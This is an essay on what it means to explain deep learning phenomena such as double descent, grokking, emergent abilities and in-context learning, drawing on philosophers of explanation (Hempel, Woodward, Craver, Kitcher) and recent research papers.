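# When a deep learning phenomenon counts as explained

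## What needs explaining, and four things "explained" can mean

Deep learning is the practice of training neural networks, which are large mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training program starts with random weights and adjusts them a little at a time until the network does well on a set of examples. People who run these programs keep finding surprising regularities in how networks train or behave. In this field, such a regularity is called a phenomenon if it is repeatable and stated precisely enough to test. Some phenomena now have names and large literatures. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, counted 149 papers at the NeurIPS 2024 conference that mention double descent, grokking or "lottery tickets" (small parts of a network that could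 have learned the task alone). Occasionally a paper claims to have explained one of these phenomena.

The weights of a neural network are numbers in a file, the rule that updates them is a line of algebra, and the training data are stored on a disk. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) points out that an experimenter can also record every intermediate value during training, and attributes the difficulty to the complexity of the process rather than to hidden information. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) compares this level of access to that of a physicist who could see and move every particle at will. Anyone with the same code, data and random seed can run the training again and get the same network, apart from small rounding differences between chips, but nobody calls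 the rerun an explanation.

### Why recomputing a result does not explain it

Philosophers met this problem long before neural networks, in the physics of gases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* describes a gas that expands into a larger container and settles at a new pressure. Even a trace of all 6 × 10²³ molecules through every collision would omit the relevant fact that a huge number of other trajectories would have ended at the same pressure. Similarly, two training runs that start from different random weights end with quite different weights but can have the same error curve. A log of everything that happened in one run doesn't show which of its billions of details the curve depended on.

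Admittedly, recomputation does answer questions about what would have happened otherwise, since the experimenter can change any setting and run the program again. But each answer takes a full training run, which for the largest models means weeks or months of computing, and the answers remain separate facts until somebody notices a pattern in them. Noticing that only the ratio of two settings mattered, for example, would be the start of an explanation.

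An explanation has to leave things out. Craver, in *When mechanistic models explain*, calls a complete description of a mechanism "utterly unilluminating" to human beings, who cannot hold that much detail in mind. Michael Strevens, whose account the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises in *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023), proposes starting with every physical influence on an event and removing those the event did not require. For a broken window, this removes the influences that determined only the pattern of the shards and keeps the impact of the rock. How much can be removed depends on the question. Someone who asks why test error falls a second time can leave out more than someone who asks why the peak sits at a particular network size.

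Brevity alone is not enough either. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of a zip file, which is shorter than the original but no easier to understand. According to Craver, the shorter account must still let us answer questions of the form "what would happen if this were different?", and a deeper explanation lets us answer more of them. As a rough test for what follows, an explanation should leave out most of the detail of a training run but still let someone say how the outcome would change, without training the network again.

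### The vocabulary of training, and four recurring phenomena

Loss is a number that measures how wrong a network's outputs are. Training loss is the loss on the examples that the program uses to adjust the weights. Test loss is the loss on other examples, which the program never sees, and it is the one people care about, because a network can get its training examples right by memorising them. In the simplest method, gradient descent, the program works out the gradient of the training loss (the direction in which small changes to the weights would raise the loss fastest) and takes a step the opposite way:

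new weights = old weights − η × gradient

The learning rate, η, sets the size of the step. Weight decay also shrinks every weight by a small fixed fraction at each step, so a weight stays large only if gradient updates keep restoring its size. Overfitting occurs when a network fits accidental features of its training examples, so that training loss keeps falling while test loss rises.

Four phenomena come up again and again in arguments about explanation.

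In double descent, test error falls, rises, and then falls again as networks trained on the same data get larger. The textbook expectation is only the first fall and then the rise, as larger networks overfit. Jeffares and van der Schaar credit the name to Mikhail Belkin and colleagues in 2019, and add that others had noticed the effect earlier.

In grokking, a network reaches perfect accuracy on its training examples early on but still does badly on test examples, which would suggest that it has memorised the answers and that more training won't help. Much later, with training accuracy still perfect, test accuracy rises sharply. Researchers see this mostly on small algorithmic datasets, such as tables of sums in modular arithmetic.

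In real networks, the sharpness, meaning the largest curvature of the training loss at the current weights, often climbs to about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then hovers there while the loss keeps falling unevenly over the long run. This is called the edge of stability, and a quadratic loss shows why it needs explaining. If the loss is ½sx², where s is the curvature and x the distance from the minimum, the gradient is sx, so each step multiplies x by 1 − ηs. With η = 0.01, the threshold 2/η is 200. At a curvature of 150 the multiplier is −0.5, so each step overshoots the minimum but lands nearer to it. At a curvature of 250 it is −1.5, and each step lands further away. By this calculation, training at the threshold should stall or blow up.

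Neural scaling laws are the most regular of the four. As model size, data or computing power grows, test loss falls as a power law, so each tenfold increase cuts the loss by the same proportion. With an exponent of 0.1, a model ten times larger would have a loss about 21 per cent lower, and one a hundred times larger about 37 per cent lower. Fitted curves usually include a floor below which the loss cannot fall.

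### Four standards of explanation

When researchers say that they have explained one of these, they have usually done one of four things, and each answers its own question.

1. Toy-model reproduction: could it arise this way? The researcher builds a much simpler system from a few chosen ingredients and shows that the effect appears in it.
2. Derivation in a solvable setting: must it arise under these assumptions? A solvable setting is a simplified model of learning whose behaviour someone can work out in formulas, and the effect has to follow from the formulas.
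3. Mechanistic identification: what in this network does it? The researcher finds the parts of a trained network that produce the behaviour and confirms their role by intervention, for instance by deleting a part or overwriting its output. A connected set of parts that together carry out an identifiable computation is a circuit.
4. Prediction of new cases: what happens next? The researcher states, before looking, what will happen in a situation that played no part in building the explanation. Fitting an explanation to results already known is accommodation, and it is easier.

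An example from outside the field makes the differences clearer. *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948) begins with a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The column drops briefly and then rises quickly, which at first seems as odd as a test error that changes direction. Hempel and Oppenheim explain that the heat reaches the glass first, so the glass expands and the mercury sinks into the extra space. The mercury then warms and rises because it expands much more than glass does.

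A crude vessel of liquid would show that a dip can happen this way if its walls warmed before its contents and its level dipped. A calculation from how much the two materials expand and how slowly heat passes through them would show that, given those facts, a dip must happen. Neither would prove that the glass causes the dip in the thermometer on the bench. To test that, one could replace the glass with a material that hardly expands and see whether the dip disappears. Someone confident in the whole account could also predict that a thermometer with thicker glass will have a longer dip, and then measure one.

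### What philosophers have required of an explanation

Hempel and Oppenheim drew a general rule from cases like the thermometer. To explain something is to deduce a description of it from true statements, which must include at least one general law and usually include the particular conditions as well. They held that prediction has the same logical form and differs only in timing, so an explanation is fully adequate only if it could have been used to predict the event. Of the four standards, this view favours derivation, and it implies that prediction should follow. The requirement that the premises be true is a problem for deep learning, because the premises of a solvable setting are true of the simplified model and at best roughly true of a real network. On Strevens's account, a false assumption does no harm if it concerns only details that make no difference to the outcome, but someone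 still has to show that they make no difference.

The best-known problem for the deductive view is the flagpole example. One can deduce the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height, the angle of the sun and the laws of light, and the deduction explains the shadow's length. One can just as validly deduce the pole's height from the length of the shadow, but that doesn't explain why the pole is that tall. The same problem arises at the edge of stability. If sharpness hovers at 200, one can deduce from the formula 2/η that the learning rate is 0.01, but the sharpness doesn't explain the learning rate, which the experimenter chose.

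The backward deduction doesn't show what depends on what, which is central to explanation in Woodward's (2000) *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*. On this view, an explanation shows how the outcome would change if someone changed the things that explain it. The change has to be an intervention, which means roughly that it acts on one variable and can affect the outcome only through that variable. Woodward's example is a barometer, whose low readings go with storms because air pressure causes both. If a random number generator picked the reading and someone nailed the needle there, the link with storms would disappear, so the reading never explained the weather. A dependence can also hold over a wider or narrower range of changes. Hooke's law describes how a spring responds to a range of pulls, and it still explains the response within that range even though it fails once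 a pull is hard enough to break the spring. One should expect at most something similar from a rule about networks.

Woodward's view favours mechanistic identification, which is tested by intervention, but it would also accept much less. A researcher who trains many networks with and without weight decay, and finds that only the networks with it grok, has learned something that Woodward counts as explanatory, though Craver would ask for more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point with a drug trial, which can establish that a drug cures patients without showing how it works.

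For Craver, an explanation of a system's behaviour must describe the parts that really produce it. A how-possibly model describes parts that would produce the behaviour if they existed and were organised in the right way, while a how-actually model describes the parts that are there. For example, a slide rule multiplies using two sticks marked with logarithmic scales, but describing it doesn't explain how most people multiply. Craver also distrusts what he calls filler terms, words like "encode", "process" and "represent" that can stand in for an activity nobody has identified and that appear often in papers on neural networks. His view favours mechanistic identification as the standard, and a toy model counts as a how-possibly explanation until somebody finds its ingredients operating in a real network.

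That can sound like a demotion, and some philosophers resist it. Suzuki and Sugawara (2026), in *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics*, cite Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which counters on a grid end up in separate blocks even though they have only a mild preference for neighbours of their own kind. The model undermined the belief that segregation requires strong prejudice, although it did not resemble a city or show how any actual city divided.

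Philosophers also disagree about how much mechanism an explanation needs. Craver holds that more relevant detail generally makes an explanation better, while critics such as Robert Batterman reply that some questions call for less. Thompson, in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, explains the difference by distinguishing the question of why a phenomenon occurs in one particular system from the question of why it occurs in many systems that differ in their details. Describing a circuit answers the first question. If double descent occurs in models whose internal parts are nothing alike, listing the parts of any one model cannot fully answer the second.

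In *Explanatory Unification*, Philip Kitcher (1981) developed the idea that to explain is to unify, and he returned to it at length in *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World*. Science explains by using the same few patterns of argument to derive many different facts, which helps to "reduce the number of facts we have to accept as ultimate". The patterns have to be restrictive, since a pattern that let us derive any statement from itself would trivially cover everything. Kitcher thought that this account also solved the flagpole problem. We already derive the sizes of things from how they came about, so a pattern that derives sizes from shadows would be an extra pattern that gives us no new conclusions. Critics doubt that counting patterns can settle what causes what, because Newton's laws let us derive the planets' present positions from their future ones with just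 as few patterns as the other way round.

Kitcher's view favours derivation in a solvable setting, provided the derivation covers more than one phenomenon. A calculation that yields only grokking would count for little. Jeffares and van der Schaar have a similar preference, for practical reasons. They want researchers to use odd phenomena to refine broad theories of deep learning, and see much less value in a separate hypothesis for each oddity.

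### The standards do not form a ladder

The four standards are mostly independent, and their numbering does not rank them by difficulty. The one exception is that deriving an effect in a solvable setting usually also reproduces it in a simple system, because a solvable setting is itself a simple system. The history of science has examples of explanations that meet various standards without meeting the others.

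We can predict a phenomenon without knowing its mechanism and before anyone has derived the prediction from a theory. Balmer's formula gives the wavelengths of the visible lines of hydrogen, in ångströms, as 3645.6 × n²/(n² − 4). For n = 3, it gives 6,562, the red line. Craver points out that nothing in the formula shows why the lines fall where they do. Niels Bohr later derived the formula from a model of the atom, and Kitcher lists that argument among the paradigms of explanation by derivation.

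A model can even provide both derivation and prediction without giving the mechanism. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published a mathematical model of the electrical pulse in a squid's giant nerve fibre. They built it partly from laws of physics and chemistry, and it yields electrical features of many kinds of neuron in many species, but they insisted that it did not explain the pulse. Craver thinks they were right, and that the explanation came gradually as others worked out the underlying mechanism. Some disagree that the 1952 model was so deficient. The dispute is about standards of explanation, since both sides accept the same facts about the squid.

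We can also know what caused an event that we could not have predicted. Kitcher repeats a stock example of a mayor who develops paresis, a late complication of untreated syphilis. The earlier infection explains the paresis, though few people with untreated syphilis get it and no doctor could have predicted that the mayor would. Similarly, interventions may establish beyond reasonable doubt what a circuit does in one trained network, but not whether another network, trained from different random initial weights, will develop the same circuit.

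Scaling laws are the opposite case. Suppose a laboratory fits a power law to its small models and correctly forecasts the loss of a model a hundred times larger. It may have no toy model, derivation or circuit to go with the forecast. Simon and colleagues list scaling laws and the edge of stability among the field's simple empirical laws, in the same row of a table as the laws of Kepler, Hooke and Snell. Craver uses Snell's law, which gives the angle at which light bends as it enters glass, as an example of a rule that people can apply perfectly without knowing why light bends. On Hempel and Oppenheim's account, however, the power law, if it is a genuine law, explains the large model's loss because it brings a particular event under a general rule. The power law itself would have no explanation until someone deduced it from something more general, as physicists deduce Galileo's law of falling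 bodies from Newton's laws.

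## Fixing the phenomenon before explaining it

All four standards depend on agreement about what needs explaining, but for the famous phenomena people often agree only on a name and the rough shape of a curve. Jeffares and van der Schaar define these phenomena as observations that appear to clash with our expectations of neural networks, so a full description has to include both the expectation and the observation. They also want researchers to do more to catalogue where a phenomenon arises and what changes its size, because researchers often have to rediscover this when they write new papers.

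In most cases it is enough to write down four things.

1. The measured quantity. In grokking, "test performance" could mean test loss or test accuracy (the share of test answers that are right), and the two curves can look quite different.
2. The axis. Double descent can appear as networks get larger or as one network trains for longer, and *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) describes both.
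3. The conditions. These include the data, the type of network, the weight decay, the size of the initial weights and the number of runs.
4. The expectation that the result violates. The textbook U-shaped curve relates test error to a model's complexity, so a plot of test error against the number of parameters (in a network, the weights) contradicts it only if that number measures complexity.

### When the axis mixes two things

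*A U-turn on Double Descent* (Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2023) argues that it often doesn't. The paper reruns the experiments in which Belkin and colleagues found double descent outside neural networks. The simplest uses decision trees, which sort examples into groups called leaves and predict the average training answer in each leaf. More leaves mean more parameters, but a tree can't have more leaves than there are training examples, and this experiment had 10,000. To increase the parameter count further, Belkin and colleagues had to start averaging several fully grown trees.

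Curth and colleagues varied the number of leaves and the number of trees separately. Adding leaves to a fixed number of trees produced an error curve that was either an ordinary U shape or fell and levelled off. Adding trees only reduced the error when the number of leaves was fixed. The second descent began exactly where the experiment switched from growing one tree to averaging many, and they could move or remove the peak by switching earlier. They found the same pattern in boosting, where each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones.

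Linear regression is a harder case because there seems to be only one way to add parameters. Once the parameters outnumber the n training examples, infinitely many settings fit the data exactly, and the usual choice is the one with the smallest coefficients. Curth and colleagues prove that this choice gives the same predictions as a two-step method. The first step condenses all the input features into n summary features without using the target values, and the second fits n coefficients to those summary features. Adding parameters beyond n therefore improves the summary features but leaves the number of fitted coefficients at n. By alternating between the two ways of adding parameters, they produced curves with several peaks.

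They then replaced the axis. All these methods predict by taking a weighted sum of the training answers, with weights sᵢ(x) that depend on the input x. Curth and colleagues define the effective number of parameters as

n × the average, over a chosen set of inputs x, of Σᵢ sᵢ(x)²

The sum of the squared weights measures how strongly random noise in the training answers would affect a prediction. For example, a method that averages the 50 most similar training examples gives each a weight of 1/50, so the squared weights sum to 1/50. With 10,000 training examples, this method has 200 effective parameters (10,000 × 1/50), while a method that copies the single most similar example has 10,000. When Curth and colleagues plotted test error against the effective number of parameters at the test inputs, all three double descent curves became U-shaped.

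Whether a second descent can appear depends on the inputs used to measure error. In the regression experiment, once the model fits its training data perfectly, it returns each training example's own answer, so its effective number of parameters at the training inputs stays at n. A second descent therefore cannot appear if error is measured on fresh answers to the same inputs, as statisticians traditionally did. Curth and colleagues suggest this as one reason double descent went unnoticed for so long.

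Curth and colleagues deliberately left deep networks out. Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar (2024), in *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens*, extended the measure to small networks by treating each training step as a small linear change, so that a network's predictions can be written in terms of the training labels. In networks with one hidden layer that learned to tell cats from dogs, the effective number of parameters at the training inputs kept rising with network size, but at the test inputs it fell once the networks were large enough to fit the training data. The approximation needs small learning rates and probably takes too much computation for very large networks. The evidence is also weaker than for trees, because Curth and colleagues could move the error peak in trees by changing when they switched methods, while Jeffares and colleagues only observed that the measure falls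 as the error does in neural networks.

Such a match can mean very little. As a parody, Jeffares and van der Schaar counted the network parameters that round to prime numbers, and the count tracked both double descent and grokking. The match with effective parameters means more, because the measure adapts one that statisticians already used, has a known connection to noise, and works for several unrelated methods. But *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) explains double descent by a rival measure, effective dimensionality, which falls as the signal in the data spreads over more parameters and determines each one less strongly. Curth and colleagues had already objected to an earlier measure, based on the curvature of the training loss, because in linear regression it does not fall once parameters outnumber examples. Whether double descent is "really" a U-shaped curve therefore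 depends partly on which measure of complexity one accepts. Plotting error against a better measure also does not replace the exact formulas that theorists have derived for error as a function of the raw parameter count, and Curth and colleagues regard those formulas as complementary to their own work.

### When the score produces the jump

Emergent abilities are skills that small language models lack and larger ones seem to acquire suddenly. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that the suddenness often comes from all-or-nothing scoring. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If it gets each token right with probability p, and errors are independent, it gets a whole answer of L tokens right with probability pᴸ. Errors are not really independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues admit, but the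 approximation gives curves much like the published ones. For a ten-token answer, it gives these values:

| Chance of getting each token right | Average number of wrong tokens | Answers entirely right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.6 | 4 | 0.6% |
| 0.7 | 3 | 2.8% |
| 0.8 | 2 | 10.7% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 34.9% |

The middle column falls steadily, but the last column stays near zero and then rises sharply. On a test of only 100 questions, the model in the first row would usually score zero and seem unable to do the task.

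Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on OpenAI's GPT-3 models by having them multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Accuracy jumped with model size when the answers had four or five digits. When they scored the same outputs by the number of tokens that would need correcting, performance improved smoothly. When they added more test questions, they found that even the smallest models got more answers entirely right than chance would predict.

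Schaeffer and colleagues also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, and found that two metrics accounted for over 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only when the model puts the most probability on the right option. That percentage would be weak evidence if most tasks used those two metrics anyway. In a more convincing test, they took tasks on which Google's LaMDA models had shown a jump and rescored them with the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no outcome is the squared gap between the model's probability and the truth, and the jumps disappeared. They also created jumps where nobody had reported any. Small networks that compress and rebuild images improve smoothly with size, but they appear to acquire the ability suddenly if one counts only images rebuilt to within a fixed error.

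The paper states that language models may still have emergent abilities, and that only some of the claimed ones appear to be artefacts. Schaeffer was less guarded with Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, saying that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric".

Later experiments count against that stronger claim. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues plotted models' scores on two sets of exam questions against their pretraining loss. Accuracy, the probability of the right answer and the Brier score all improved markedly only once the loss fell below a certain value. They therefore proposed defining emergence by loss, changing the axis as well as the metric.

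In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on additions of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40. For each network size they used hundreds of random seeds, which set the initial weights and the order of the data. At many sizes the runs fell into two groups, one that could handle the longer sums and one that mostly could not. A plot with one run per size cannot show this split. As networks grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, although the most common result jumped from failure to success. The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous measure of loss. There was also a real threshold at three layers, where successful runs first appeared abruptly, but most runs succeeded only at larger sizes.

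They found something similar in a real language model with half a billion parameters. They reset its last layers to random values and retrained it 80 times on news text mixed with 10 per cent exam questions. In some runs the model never learned to answer in the multiple-choice format and scored near zero, while in the rest it scored at least 25 per cent, the score expected from guessing. A model three times as large reached that level in every run.

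The metric critique holds for the cases that Schaeffer and colleagues rescored, but it doesn't cover all sudden abilities. The results of Zhao and colleagues also change the question from why an ability appears at a certain size to why only some runs of the same size learn it. Based on ten seeds at each of five model sizes, *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) proposes that an ability appears when a run happens to learn the patterns of attention between tokens that the task needs.

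### When the result depends on the conditions

Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, took a similar approach to grokking. The model was a transformer with only 11,856 parameters, which trains in about a minute on an ordinary processor. The tasks were in modular arithmetic, where only the remainder counts (7 + 5 = 2 modulo 10). A run counted as grokked if its best accuracy on held-out questions reached 0.70. Ootani reported how many seeds grokked under each condition, usually out of ten or more.

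Whether the model grokked depended heavily on the share of possible questions in the training data. When the task was to compute a·b + c·d modulo 10, none of five seeds grokked with 10 per cent of the questions, three did with 20 per cent, and all five did with 40 per cent. It also depended on the number of possible answers. With 2,000 training questions, all ten seeds grokked modulo 8, but only four did modulo 10.

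For a + b modulo 10, the share of runs that grokked rose from 20 per cent without weight decay to 27 per cent at 0.01 and 90 per cent at 0.1, then fell to zero at 1.0. Ootani gives ten seeds for each setting, but ten runs cannot give a rate of 27 per cent. The figure matches another experiment with the same task and weight decay, in which 81 of 300 runs succeeded.

That experiment changed only the rounding. Computers round as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The order depends on how many processor threads share the work. Ootani trained 300 seeds with one thread and again with four. The outcome changed for 49 seeds, but the totals were close, at 74 and 81 successes. Moving from an ordinary processor to a graphics chip changed the outcome for 19 of 100 seeds, with totals of 86 and 85 successes.

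Anyone who compared single runs could easily have credited the hardware with an effect. Ootani nearly did, because early results suggested that a graphics chip cut the rate of grokking from 95 to 45 per cent, but the difference vanished in the paired comparison. The model also appeared unable to learn a·b + c·d modulo 10, because none of ten seeds grokked it with about 8 per cent of the questions for training. With 40 per cent, the same model learned it almost perfectly. Ootani lists this among the misleading single-run stories, but all ten seeds had failed, so the remedy was to vary the conditions rather than run more seeds.

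The study covers one tiny network and moduli no larger than 10. Some of the numbers also depend on the cutoff. Raising it from 0.70 to 0.80 lowers the 90 per cent to 70. More importantly, accuracy on the training questions ran only slightly ahead of accuracy on the held-out ones, without the long gap that made grokking famous. Ootani's results are good evidence about when a small network generalises, but they provide little evidence about why generalisation sometimes comes so late.

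### One name, several questions

Grokking raises at least three questions: why memorisation comes first, why generalisation happens at all, and why the change looks abrupt. Bertolotti and Cazzola (2026), in *A Survey on Grokking*, find conflicting evidence for most of the proposed mechanisms and think several may operate at different stages.

In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) address why memorisation comes first. They divide a network into its last layer, which turns internal features into an answer, and the earlier layers, which produce those features. In modular addition and two other algorithmic tasks, the last layer adapts quickly to the training examples while the features improve slowly. The network can therefore fit its training data before its features are good enough for new examples.

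Weight decay evidently helps networks grok, but it can't be necessary in every case. In a popular account of why these networks generalise at all, large weights can fit the training data in many ways that fail on new examples, while the solutions that generalise have weights in a smaller, narrower range. Weight decay slowly shrinks the weights until they reach that range. However, Bertolotti and Cazzola cite experiments in which networks grokked even when the training rule pushed their weights to grow, and two of Ootani's ten runs without weight decay also generalised.

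Part of the abruptness comes from plotting accuracy, as with emergent abilities. Bertolotti and Cazzola report that Boaz Barak and colleagues found a hidden measure of progress that improved steadily while accuracy stayed flat. This is evidence against the idea that the network moves at random among solutions that fit the training data until it happens to reach one that generalises. Chou and colleagues likewise found that the features improve gradually throughout. However, the choice of metric doesn't explain why the features take so long to develop.

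The name "grokking" also covers different experiments. Researchers have produced grokking on images of handwritten digits by starting with unusually large weights. Jeffares and colleagues used a similar set-up with ordinary initial weights, and their network generalised after about 100 steps instead of 100,000. Chou and colleagues concluded that in the handwriting case the features get worse early in training, and that the delay is an artefact of the training recipe. An explanation that works for modular addition may not apply to handwritten digits. Splitting a phenomenon also affects when it counts as explained, because researchers may explain its parts in different years.

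### Does dissolving a puzzle explain it?

There is a good case that tracing a phenomenon to how results are measured or plotted explains it. On Woodward's view, an explanation shows what an outcome depends on. Schaeffer and colleagues showed this for emergent abilities by scoring the same outputs differently, and Curth and colleagues showed it for double descent in trees by moving the peak. And if a phenomenon is a clash with expectation, as Jeffares and van der Schaar define it, nothing puzzling remains once the clash is removed.

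On the other hand, the original curves are still there. Someone who needs every digit of a sum to be right will still find one model useless and a somewhat larger one useful. Schaeffer and colleagues assume, without explaining why, that the error per token falls smoothly with model size. Test error also still falls again as networks get wider. For linear regression, Curth and colleagues explain this fall by the improvement in the summary features, but for neural networks, Jeffares and colleagues measured a drop in effective parameters without establishing what causes the drop.

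I consider a dissolved puzzle only partly explained. We learn why the result seemed to contradict what we believed, but not why the underlying quantity behaves as it does. For example, there is good evidence that the jump in GPT-3's arithmetic scores comes from all-or-nothing scoring, but that evidence doesn't support the much broader claim that emergent abilities have been explained.

### Phenomena that rarely occur in practice

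The conditions also determine how useful an explanation is to people who build models. Jeffares and van der Schaar call double descent, grokking and lottery tickets "edge cases" because they challenge our intuitions but rarely appear in practical applications. Double descent generally doesn't show up in published studies of how language and image models scale, and theory and experiments suggest that suitable regularisation (weight decay and other methods that limit overfitting) removes it. Grokking becomes less extreme as datasets grow, and attempts to observe the standard effect in realistic settings had failed when Jeffares and van der Schaar were writing. The original method for finding a lottery ticket requires training the whole network first, which defeats the purpose. Even so, the papers that introduced the three phenomena had 7,272 citations in total by June 2025.

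Jeffares and van der Schaar answer three objections. The first is that curiosity is reason enough to study something. They reply that they are asking only for more thought about usefulness, and that most researchers in this field want their work to be useful eventually. The second is that researchers already know all this. They reply that many papers still try to resolve a single oddity without connecting it to anything broader. The third is that nobody can tell in advance which theories will be useful. They accept that such forecasts are noisy but think they are better than chance, as funding bodies assume whenever they choose between proposals.

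A harder objection is that an effect can be rare because standard practice suppresses it. If regularisation removes double descent, anyone who wants to weaken the regularisation needs to know when the peak will return. Rarity is therefore a poor guide to which explanations will be useful, though this doesn't refute Jeffares and van der Schaar, who value odd cases as tests of broad theories. They also limit their argument to edge cases, and accept that even a narrow explanation of a phenomenon common in practice may be well worth having.

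## Judging a reproduction in a toy model

Once researchers agree on what the phenomenon is, the easiest way to start explaining it is usually to build a much smaller toy model that reproduces it. A successful reproduction shows that the chosen ingredients are enough to produce the effect, but not that they are necessary or that the original network uses them.

### Two lookup tables that grok

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, built an unusually clean toy. They think that a network that groks contains two families of circuits that both fit the training data, and that weight decay gradually shifts the network from one to the other. This explanation has three ingredients:

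1. One family generalises to test examples, and the other only memorises the training examples.
2. The generalising circuits are more efficient, meaning that they need smaller weights to give equally confident answers.
3. The generalising circuits are slower to learn.

To check that these are enough, they wrote a simulation without a neural network. Each family is a fixed lookup table that, for each question, gives one of 113 possible answers a score of 1 and the rest 0. Both tables pick the right answer to every training question. On test questions, the generalising table is still right, but the memorising table picks a wrong answer.

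The simulation multiplies the generalising table by an adjustable strength G and the memorising table by an adjustable strength M, then adds the results. On a training question, the right answer scores G + M. On a test question, the right answer scores G and the memorising table's wrong answer scores M, so the system gets test questions right only once G exceeds M.

Gradient descent raises both strengths, because higher scores for right answers reduce the training loss. A penalty that stands in for weight decay holds them down. For a table of strength w, it is proportional to

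P² × w^(5/3)

where P is the size of the network weights that the table would need at a strength of 1. Varma and colleagues set P to 1 for the generalising table and 2 for the memorising table, so the same strength costs four times as much in the memorising table.

In the toy model, each table's strength is the product of two numbers, whose starting values control how fast the table is learned. Gradient descent changes each number at a rate proportional to the other. One number starts at zero for both tables. The other starts at 1 for the memorising table and 0.005 for the generalising table, so the first training step strengthens the memorising table 40,000 times as much.

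| Run | P, generalising table | P, memorising table | Starting number, generalising table | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three ingredients | 1 | 2 | 0.005 | Falls long after training loss |
| Efficiency reversed | 4 | 2 | 0.005 | Stays high |
| Equal speeds | 1 | 2 | 1 | Falls along with training loss |

In the first run, the memorising table fits the training data quickly, and its strength settles where the penalty cancels the benefit of more confident answers. The generalising table is still so weak that its penalty is almost zero, so it keeps growing. It becomes noticeable only at about step 2,500 and then displaces the memorising table. According to a theorem in the paper, the loss with these settings is lowest when the generalising table is eight times as strong as the memorising table.

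The other two runs show that the simulation needs both the efficiency difference and the speed difference to grok. Varma and colleagues did not run it without a generalising table, but without one it could not have got the test answers right. None of this shows that every case of grokking needs the same ingredients. They describe the simulation as "a validation of the three ingredients, rather than as a quantitative prediction" of how known examples unfold. They add that the clearest difference is that real networks have to learn their circuits, while the simulation has them from the start.

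The slow start is also built in by hand, and Varma and colleagues leave open why generalising circuits develop more slowly in real networks. The simulation has only two tables, and they acknowledge that their explanation relies on there being no intermediate circuits, which could blur the sharp transition. They consider the reliance on weight decay their biggest limitation, because networks sometimes grok without it. They suspect that gradient descent has some other tendency to favour efficient circuits, in which case the second ingredient would still hold without weight decay, but this is speculation.

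### Gradient descent inside a prompt

Large language models can pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, an ability called in-context learning. If the prompt gives three English words with their French translations and then a fourth English word, the model will usually supply the French, although its weights have not changed. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) proposed that the model fits a small inner model to the examples by gradient descent as it processes the prompt.

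Their toy task is linear regression. Each prompt contains N pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) that follow the same hidden linear rule, and then a new input x whose y the model has to predict. Suppose that we start with a rule that always predicts zero and take one step of gradient descent on the average squared error. The new rule predicts

(η/N) × Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ · x)

Attention is the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. For each token, an attention layer computes a query, which it compares with a key from every token in the context. It then adds up the tokens' values in proportion to how well their keys match. Standard transformers first apply a function called softmax, which turns the matches into positive shares that sum to one. Linear attention leaves this out, so its output is simply

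Σᵢ valueᵢ × (keyᵢ · query)

The two formulas are identical if the keys are the xᵢ, the query is x, and the values are the yᵢ multiplied by η/N. For example, take the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), a new input of 3, and a learning rate of 0.4. Both formulas give 0.2 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 6, which is exactly right because the learning rate happens to suit these examples.

The construction proves only that suitable weights exist. Von Oswald and colleagues then trained a linear-attention layer on random regression tasks, mostly with ten input variables and ten examples. Its predictions nearly matched those of one gradient descent step with the best learning rate. After correcting for a difference in scale, they could average its weights with the constructed ones without changing the loss. When they made the inputs or the hidden rules larger than in training, the layer's errors grew just as gradient descent's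 did. Together, these results are much better evidence that the trained layer implements gradient descent than two similar learning curves would be.

The match became looser as the models became more like real transformers. Models with several layers did better than plain gradient descent, and matched only a variant that also transforms the inputs at each step. For five layers, this variant needed ten extra tuned numbers. When von Oswald and colleagues put softmax and normalisation (a step that rescales a layer's internal values) back in, the match was worse. They limit their findings to small transformers and simple regression problems. But they also hypothesise that language models learn in context by similar mechanisms, and the paper's title has no restriction.

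### The dispute over real language models

In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) separate two claims. The first is that, for a given task, some set of weights makes a transformer equivalent to gradient descent. The second is that training on ordinary text produces such weights. The regression experiments support only the first claim, because von Oswald and colleagues trained their models on the same kind of prompt that they tested them on, whereas language models are trained to predict the next word of ordinary text.

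Shen and colleagues' arguments against the second claim vary in strength. They calculate that in a model the size of Meta's LLaMA-7B, the construction would make more than 99.99 per cent of the entries in certain weight matrices zero, and they find far fewer near zero. But von Oswald and colleagues had pointed out that only the products of certain matrices need to match, and two matrices with few zeros can have a product with many.

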